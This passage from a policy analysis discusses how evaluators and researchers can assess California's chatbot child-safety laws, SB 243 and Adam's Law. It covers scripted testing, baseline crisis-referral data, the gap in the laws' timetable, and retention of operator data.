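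Scripted tests should start at the same time, on the services users are likely to move to as well as the main ones, because testers can't go back to an earlier version of a chatbot after its operator updates it. Testers should also record which safeguards each app shows in each state, since evaluators will need this to decide which states can serve as comparisons.

The state will soon have the SB 243 reports for 2026, which come too late to evaluate SB 243 but could provide a baseline of crisis referrals for evaluating Adam's Law. Operators should record any changes in how they detect distress and run the old and new methods side by side for a few months. Maintainers of incident databases should do the same when they change their definition of an incident.

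Evaluators should also prepare for a gap in the legal timetable. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, but most of the replacement duties start six months later. Operators may well keep the old safeguards. But if some drop the three-hour reminders in January and add the new limits in July, an evaluator with monthly data could see whether children's use of those operators' apps rises and then falls, and whether their use of other apps moves the opposite way.

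Researchers will also need access to operators' data. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data, but the final law does not. It keeps the audit reports that operators give the Attorney General confidential and requires operators to publish only high-level summaries. From July 2027, if an operator has warned a parent of a credible threat, or knows that a child died or was seriously hurt because of its chatbot, it must keep for at least three years any conversations that indicate the child's serious self-harm or risk of it. Researchers who want comparable records from before then will have to ask operators to start keeping them now.
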